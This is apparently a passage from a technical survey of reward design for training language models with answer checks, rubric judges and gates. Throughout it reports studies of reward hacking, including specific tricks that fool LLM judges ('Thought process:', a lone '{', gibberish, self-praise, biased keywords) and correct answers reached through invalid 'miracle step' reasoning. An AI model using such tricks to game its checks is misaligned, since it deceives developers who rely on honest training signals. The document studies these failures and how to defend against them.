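J is the difference between the average rewards of correct and wrong answers when R = c. Learning slows as J shrinks, stops when J is zero, and reverses when J is negative. Some models tolerate a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which reversing the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered a model's final score on MATH-500 only from 75.9% to 72.0%. But a Llama model collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30%.

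By this measure, the lenient reward model (J = 0.45) is a better check than the Math-Verify library (J = 0.37). But J doesn't measure whether the model being trained can learn to cause the check's mistakes, which seems to matter more. In Tao and colleagues' judge-only run, the same reward model's scores rose while accuracy fell to almost zero.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an otherwise perfect check on decimal arithmetic. Without these errors, the model reached 85.6% accuracy, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary. In one set of runs, the check accepted any response that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, because the model could open with the word and still do the sum. When it was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% as the model began to write Python-like code followed by an invented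 output.

A faulty check's initial error rate poorly predicted how much damage it did. One check accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one, on either side. Another accepted them on only one side, so it made fewer mistakes at the start, but it produced worse models.

False negatives did much less harm. When the check rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy improved after a delay. This is somewhat reassuring for gates built on strict rules, since a model can often learn to write answers in the form that the rules accept. It can't do so if the form is unpredictable, as when the reference lists 10 to 14 before −2 to 2. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a check rejects everything in some domain, training there can at best plateau.

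None of these runs included a rubric. With a gate, the word "Certainly" would have earned a wrong answer its judge score as well.

### When the check is a language model

A language model can recognise that two differently written answers are the same, but it may also accept a wrong answer that is argued persuasively, or even a response with no argument at all. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a model with Qwen2.5-72B as the check, which was given the question, the response and the reference answer. The trained model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opening such as "Thought process:", and the check kept accepting them.

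The researchers then submitted such openings to other checkers. On a set of general questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 67.0% of the time, GPT-4o 28.9%, o1 3.4% and Claude 4 0.5%. The better models of 2025 were already much harder to fool, but size alone didn't help, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 accepted it only 11.7% of the time. A model trained specifically to check answers accepted a single blank space on 66.8% of problems from the MATH dataset.

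Huang and colleagues got a very different result for Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted an average of only 1.2% of similar tricks in their tests on mathematics problems. The instructions and the type of question evidently matter a lot, so a developer should try such tricks on the exact set-up that will be used in training.

A rubric gives a gate some protection against empty responses. Suppose the check accepts "Thought process:" 67% of the time, and the model can otherwise solve 40% of problems with explanations that score 0.9. If the check alone sets the reward, the trick earns 0.67 on average and honest work earns 0.40. With a gate at w = 0.5 and a judge that gives the trick 0, the averages are

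$$0.67 \times 0.5 = 0.335 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.40 \times 0.95 = 0.38$$

so honest work wins narrowly. At 30% accuracy it would lose. A persuasive wrong answer that gets past the check is more dangerous, because the judge probably likes it too.

### Better rules

Many false negatives have trivial causes. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning and gave them to four widely used checkers. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures for Math-Verify with its default settings. For example, it accepted one half but rejected one half followed by a full stop. It also rejected 37.5% of rewritten sets.

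Those shares depend on how many rewrites of each kind Xin included. In Xu and colleagues' sample of real responses, the most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then notation. Writing rules for every phrasing is harder than writing one to strip a full stop.

A program can sort the elements of both sets before comparing them, and it would then have accepted the reordered answer above. But it must not sort the coordinates when the question asks for a point, because (2, 3) and (3, 2) are different points. Each question in the data therefore needs a label for its answer type.

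Loose rules can also let wrong answers through. One of Xin's checkers allows a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepts 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was 10,000 or higher. The same checker returned no verdict on 12.7% of inputs. Training code that turns a crash into c = 0 would deny those responses rubric credit, so it would be better to leave them out of the group.

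### A second check on rejected answers

Rules rarely accept a wrong answer, so a developer can keep the answers they accept and send only the rejected ones to a language model. Huang and colleagues used an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model as the second check. The average score over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 57.3%, and training took 25.7% longer. Gupta and Joshi report that Xu and colleagues' small second checker raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added about 6% to the time per step.

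Most of the answers that reach the second check are wrong, so its own errors matter. On the kind of problems used for training, Huang and colleagues' second checker recovered half of the wrongly rejected answers, but 30% of the answers it restored were wrong. A gate would give each of those wrong answers its full judge score.

Making the second check more accurate can backfire. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model for checking, which raised its recall on rejected answers from 49% to 62% and made its acceptances more reliable. After about 450 training iterations, the model being trained learned to get past it with a single "{" or a long string of gibberish, and accuracy then collapsed. Another checker, xVerify, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first, showed no sign of exploitation in a similar run. That is only one run, but it fits their tests, in which written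 reasoning gave a response more chances to steer the verdict.

Limiting the checker to comparing a final answer with the reference, rather than solving the problem or assessing the argument, also helps. A program can first extract the answer and reject anything empty, so the checker never receives the persuasive text around it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues found that removing the question from the checker's instructions made it much harder to fool. However, some comparisons need the question. For instance, 0.5π and 90° are the same angle but not the same number.

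They also retrained a checker with 20,000 extra examples, each containing only the first sentence of a solution and labelled incorrect. The retrained checker accepted almost none of their tricks, but they didn't test it in a training run. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar defence that did prevent collapse in training, but a new search still found tokens that the improved checkers accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

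*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares training with rule-based and model-based answer checks. A strong model matters most when answers are hard to verify, but either check works for competition problems with numerical answers.

### Checking one criterion at a time

Yu and colleagues apply program checks inside the rubric. Their method, for questions about images, treats each criterion separately:

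1. When writing the rubric, a language model marks each criterion as checkable by a program or not. Checkable values include text, expressions, times, lists and positions in the image.
2. For a checkable criterion, a second model extracts the relevant value from the response. It can't see the correct value, so it can't copy it.
3. A program compares the two values.
4. For any other criterion, the second model acts as a judge and gives 0, 0.5 or 1.

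About 61% of the criteria in the data for this second model were checkable. The model does not receive the image either, because it might work out the answer from the image and credit the response with that answer.

In one example, the question asks which of several books is cheapest. The response surrounds the prices with integrals and limits, states that everything cancels, and never names a book. The extractor found no answer, so the program gave the response 0. A judge without the program gave it full credit.

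To measure this more broadly, Yu and colleagues built 1,000 bad responses of four kinds. The table shows how often each version gave undeserved credit.

| Bad responses | Full method | Nothing hidden from the model | No program check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.7% | 15.1% |
| Off topic | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| Written to deceive | 18.0% | 22.4% | 21.2% |

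The program check helps only a little. Responses written to deceive received undeserved credit on checkable criteria 21.4% of the time, compared with 13.7% on judged criteria. The program compares answers exactly, so the errors probably come from the extractor. For example, if a response derives two roots and chooses the wrong one, the extractor may report the right one.

Models trained this way averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on 15 benchmarks than models trained on the answer check alone. The comparison changes the whole reward at once, so it doesn't show how much the program checks contributed.

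Yu and colleagues also give a response no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. The risk of a false negative therefore grows with each essential criterion. Their trained model scored 95.0% of individual criteria correctly, but it scored every criterion correctly on only 87.3% of responses.

The gate also penalizes small errors heavily. Suppose a response copies two essential pieces of text with 95% accuracy, and every other response copies both perfectly. Neither copy gets full credit, so the response at best partly meets two essential criteria and earns nothing.

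## What the judge can still be misled about when the answer is correct

A correctness gate doesn't prevent the judge from making mistakes on correct answers. A response can reach the correct answer through reasoning that doesn't support it, and a judge can give a correct response extra credit for material that makes it worse.

### Right answers from invalid reasoning

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 9,000 mathematics problems, using only an answer check. Four annotators then looked for invalid reasoning behind the model's correct answers and sorted what they found into six types. One example in the taxonomy is cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4.

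| Type | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without checking that x isn't 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3 and declares the rule true for all n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the correct result after a confused derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes that the largest triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true | 18 |
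| Irrelevant error | Finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these flaws are much worse than others. One extra sentence can often fix a neglected precondition, but a miracle step leaves no derivation to fix. In one example, the problem asked for every pair of functions satisfying an equation. The model tried two pairs that failed, then wrote down the correct pair without explaining where it came from. It tested that pair only at n = 1 and declared it the only solution.

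People reviewed 859 solutions with correct answers, from this model and a rubric-trained one, and found 304 (35%) unsound. The share was 14% on MATH500, 41% on AIME 2024 and 53% on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. So a correct answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning on harder problems.

Stronger models made the same kinds of mistake. Mang and colleagues chose 32 questions on which all of their model's correct answers had come from unsound reasoning, and gave them to leading models of 2025. Annotators found unsound reasoning behind a correct answer in 4 of 29 cases for GPT-5 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. The questions were unusually prone to this problem, and o4-mini often left out steps, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary problems or newer models.

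Miracle steps may come partly from memory. When the researchers' model had to answer without any reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely outputs for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. For problems with miracle steps, the figure was 83%, compared with 63% for problems with other unsound solutions. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the model remembering an answer and switching to it when its derivation fails.

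### Why a gate can reinforce a miracle step

A good rubric judge should give a miracle step a low score. With a hard gate, the low score often doesn't make miracle steps less likely, because every correct response also earns 1 − w for its answer. Suppose a group of eight responses contains one sound solution with a judge score of 0.9, one correct answer reached through a miracle step with a score of 0.1, and six wrong answers with scores of 0.2 each.

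| Reward | Sound solution | Miracle step | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check alone | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Hard gate, w = 0.5 | +2.24 | +1.07 | −0.55 |
| Hard gate, w = 0.9 | +2.59 | +0.18 | −0.46 |
| Judge alone | +2.62 | −0.73 | −0.31 |

Even at w = 0.9, the gate only slows the growth of miracle steps. If the response with the miracle step is the only correct one in its group, its advantage is +2.65 at any w below 1. This will probably happen on the problems where models are most prone to miracle steps. Mang and colleagues' model answered competition problems correctly less than 20% of the time, so most of its groups would have few correct responses.

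### A rubric reward used alone

Mang and colleagues' remedy matches the last row of the table. Their rubric reward replaces the answer check, so it is neither gated by that check nor added to it. They mention a mixture of three quarters rubric reward and one quarter answer reward, but only in a chart of response lengths. Their results therefore show how much a rubric aimed at reasoning can help, but not how best to combine it with an answer check.

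Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a ten-point rubric for each problem. The rubric has to accept any valid method, and it awards points for specific actions such as checking a precondition or stating why one step follows from another. A small Qwen3 model then learns to reproduce Gemini's scores. During reinforcement learning, the Qwen3 model scores each solution from 0 to 10, and this score becomes a reward between 0 and 1.

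In the main test, the model had 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem. A problem counted as solved if at least one attempt had both the correct answer and reasoning that Gemini accepted. The rubric reward raised the share of solved problems from 26.7% to 62.6%. When only the answer had to be correct, the share rose from 57.9% to 83.9%, so the model didn't give up accuracy to get better reasoning. The conference version of the paper, *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Yuan, Mang and colleagues, 2026), has the same main result.

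With so many attempts, Gemini's rare mistakes can matter. In the comparison with human reviewers, it accepted only 9 of the 304 unsound solutions. But if a model produced 50 unsound solutions to one problem, and Gemini's errors were independent, Gemini would have a 78% chance of accepting at least one. This could inflate both models' scores, especially on problems where a model often reaches the right answer.

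Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer, more detailed solutions. One problem shows both changes. It applies the same three-step process to a point six times and asks where the point began. The answer-trained model confused single steps with full runs of the process and undid two runs instead of six. Its answer was still correct because two runs happen to return any point to its starting place. The rubric-trained model proved and used this fact, then made a harmless slip while checking its answer.

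However, these counts leave out unsound solutions to which Gemini gave a perfect rubric score. Mang and colleagues excluded them because a rubric reward could not have corrected them. These are the most worrying cases when a model is learning to satisfy a judge, so the 71% fall in miracle steps probably overstates the improvement in reasoning. Their reward model's score is informative, since 98.2% of the solutions it scored 0 were unsound, but 17.6% of those it scored 10 were unsound too.

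### Longer answers that satisfy more criteria

A response can also have sound reasoning and still gain undeserved credit. To track undeserved new credit in their medical runs, and in similar runs on science questions, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated

$$E = \frac{\sum_j v_j n_j u_j}{\sum_j v_j n_j}$$

over all the criteria for a fixed set of test prompts. Here $v_j$ is a criterion's weight, $n_j$ is 1 if the training judge has just begun to credit it, and $u_j$ is 1 if all three reference judges reject that credit. The reference judges were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Because all three must disagree with the training judge, E probably understates the problem.

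On science questions, E rose from 63% to 75% with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and stayed between 19% and 28% with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. E was higher with both judges than in the medical runs. Training larger models, up to 32 billion parameters, didn't change the pattern with the weak medical judge.

The two judges made similar kinds of mistake, although the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of the mistakes, a criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response didn't say, and in 29% it accepted a related statement in place of the required one. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones might prevent some of either judge's mistakes.

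Even correct judgments can reward a worse response if the rubric leaves out important faults. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the one trained on medical questions under the strong judge. With the rubric in front of them, the reference judges preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. Their ratings without the rubric, on seven-point scales, changed as follows:

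| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The weighting of the rubrics is a likely explanation. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to criteria that check whether claims are true or penalize unwanted content. During training, responses went from satisfying 27.6% of the first kind to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind they satisfied fell slightly. Responses also became longer and made more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train with rebalanced rubrics, so they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline.

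These runs used only a rubric reward, so they are limited evidence about gating. If the questions had short answers that a program could check, a gate would remove all credit when the main answer was wrong, which might prevent some of the loss in factual correctness. It would not penalize false statements elsewhere in the response, irrelevance or length. If a response gives the right drug and dose, then adds three paragraphs of background, one of them wrong, it still passes the check, and a rubric that rewards coverage may rate it above a short and accurate answer. The effect should therefore have the same direction among correct responses, though its size may differ. Fan and colleagues' gated reasoning score rose more slowly than the ungated one, so a gate may at least delay the problem.

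One of Mahmoud and colleagues' tools could help detect it. They had the model write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those responses became without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to do what the rubric asks unprompted. The difference tracked the reference judges' scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run, and the two reached their best values within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak judge, by contrast, the training reward kept rising after the reference judges' scores had peaked. The measure needs no outside judge, so a developer could try it in gated training too.

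Zhang and colleagues used a gated reward to train web-search agents. When they removed the rubric's requirement that the evidence connect to the agent's final answer, accuracy on BrowseComp fell from 17.5% to 15.1%, close to the 14.7% they got from the answer check alone. Without that requirement, an agent that has the correct answer can earn extra credit by citing true facts that have nothing to do with how it found the answer. These figures come from single runs, so chance could explain some of the 2.4-point drop, but the result fits the expectation that a gated rubric is useful only if its criteria are hard to meet with irrelevant material.

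### How quickly a model finds a judge's bias

In ordinary training, several judge biases can act at once, and nobody knows a response's true quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a known bias to a rubric judge. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B gave a response its ordinary rubric score q, and another looked for a particular feature. The reward was

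$$R = q + 0.5b$$

where b is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were certain words, a certain format, phrases of blessing, and praise of the response itself.

They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on instruction following and on medical questions. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bias while its ordinary rubric score stalled or fell. The time this took varied widely, and the table compares it with an odds ratio from the first 60 training steps. This ratio is the odds of finding the feature in a successful response divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one.

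| Task | Favoured feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Medical | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |

The model learned to exploit a bias sooner when the favoured feature tended to appear in good responses. Wang and colleagues suggest that as the model improves at the task, it also produces the feature more often and so has more chances to receive the bonus. They had only six runs, but the biases were exploited in the same order when they changed the size of the bonus.

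Once a model has found a bias, how quickly it exploits that bias depends on how easily it can produce the feature. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B used the favoured words every time but produced the required format only 66% of the time. In training, the format bias spread slowly, while the other exploited features became at least 40 percentage points more common within 100 steps.

None of these runs used a gate, so we have to infer its effect. A response with the favoured feature always earns the 0.5 bonus without a gate, but would earn it only for a correct answer with one. The average bonus for such responses would then be 0.1 if the model is right 20% of the time and 0.45 if it is right 90% of the time. A gate should therefore delay exploitation most on hard problems and give little protection on easy ones. It would give the least protection in groups where every answer is correct, because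 GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can turn a small bonus into a full-sized advantage.

The drop in task performance is less likely to carry over to training with a gate. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the model trained without an added bias scored 33.3%, and the models that exploited a bias scored between 23.7% and 27.3%. If a program checked whether each response followed its instructions, a gate would give no credit to the failures behind this decline, so the model could gain from praising itself only if it also followed the instructions.

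### Letting the rubric control the answer's credit

A gate can also work in the opposite direction, so that a bad rubric verdict takes away the credit for a correct answer. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V-Rubrics*, use such a veto to train an 8-billion-parameter model on questions about images. Their rubrics include pitfalls, which are common mistakes or invented details. Leaving out a separate format reward, the reward is

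$$R = v\,[(1-w)c + wq]$$

where v is 0 if the judge confirms that the response fell into a pitfall, and 1 otherwise. A wrong answer can still earn wq, as with addition. A correct answer that falls into a pitfall earns nothing.

The veto depends on accurate pitfalls. Gemini 3 Pro has access to the image when it writes them, but the judge receives only the response and the criterion's text. If Gemini misreads a chart and lists the correct value as a pitfall, the judge can't detect the error and will cancel credit for responses that give that value.

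Rubrics raised the average score on four measures of general and academic questions from 66.25 to 67.74. A more detailed version, which scores the criteria separately and credits only the text up to the sentence that supports each verdict, reached 68.04. That version scored 62.45 on seven measures of visual mathematics, charts and logic, compared with 61.94 for the answer check alone. Tian and colleagues didn't compare versions with and without the veto, and the batch sizes also differed between the main runs. The experiment therefore supports adding rubrics to an answer check but doesn't show whether the veto helped.

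Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, do compare a rubric gate with adding the same kind of rubric judgments to the reward. Most of their tasks have a reference answer but no automatic check. Their main reward measures how probable the reference answer becomes after the model's reasoning, with more weight on the words whose probability depends most on that reasoning. The rubric then decides whether the whole group trains the model:

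1. The starting model writes a short list of yes-or-no criteria, and the program confirms that the reference answer meets them all.
2. At least one response in the group must meet each criterion.
3. Each response in the top quarter by reward must meet at least 60% of the criteria.
4. If the group fails either test, the program discards it but keeps the prompt for later.

The gate was motivated by a failure on ParaRev, a task in which the model revises a scientific paragraph in response to reviewers' comments. Sometimes every response in a group left the paragraph unchanged. Their rewards still differed slightly, GRPO magnified the differences, and the model eventually stopped revising altogether.

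The table shows the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's. RaR-Medicine is a set of medical questions.

| Use of the rubric | ParaRev | RaR-Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Half of the reward | 54.6 | 52.1 |
| Accepts or rejects groups | 61.6 | 56.1 |
| Accepts or rejects groups, with prompt filter | 63.7 | 57.6 |

The paper's direct comparison takes the gate's result from the last row, which also includes a filter that removes uninformative prompts. Without the filter, the gate still beat the added rubric by 7.0 points on ParaRev and 4.0 on RaR-Medicine. The model with the added rubric also stopped revising paragraphs, as did the model with no rubric.

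Accepting or rejecting groups probably removes much of the incentive to pad a response, because a response earns nothing extra for meeting more criteria than the tests require. The model still learned to meet the criteria. After training with the gate and filter, it satisfied 81.4% of them on new ParaRev prompts, up from 46.2%.

But Xu and colleagues' gate accepts or rejects whole groups of responses, so it can't remove a single bad one. A response that fails every criterion can stay if the rest of its group does well enough, and training then makes it more likely if its main reward is above average. The gate also rejected 19.6% of the groups on ParaRev, so the model lost training signal on some of the prompts it handled worst.

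### Which mistakes each gate catches

The fraction problem shows the difference between gating the rubric's credit on the answer and gating the answer's credit on the rubric. Response B falls into the rubric's pitfall. With w = 0.5 and the same judge scores as before, the advantages are:

| Response | Answer gates rubric | Pitfall gates answer | Both gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and well explained | +1.23 | +1.26 | +1.32 |
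| D: the bare answer | +0.37 | +0.41 | +0.61 |
| B: cancels the 6s | −0.08 | −1.49 | −0.97 |
| C: sound method with a slip | −1.53 | −0.18 | −0.97 |

The answer gate strongly discourages C and barely affects B, while the pitfall gate does the reverse. The answer gate is usually more reliable, so a developer who is most concerned about persuasive wrong answers should start with it.

Using only the pitfall gate can worsen the problem of persuasive wrong answers on hard questions. Suppose a group of four responses contains one that reaches the correct answer through a miracle step the judge catches, a persuasive wrong answer that scores 0.9, and two poor wrong answers that score 0.2 each. The correct response receives a reward of 0, the persuasive wrong one 0.45, and the poor ones 0.10 each. The resulting advantages are +1.68 for the persuasive wrong answer and −0.95 for the correct response.

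With both gates, every response in that group receives 0, so the model learns neither the miracle step nor the persuasive wrong answer. However, even more hard problems then provide no training signal, including some on which the judge wrongly confirmed a pitfall in the only correct solution. A model can also avoid pitfalls by leaving out its reasoning, as response D does. To prevent that, a developer could give credit only to responses that show the steps the judge needs to check.
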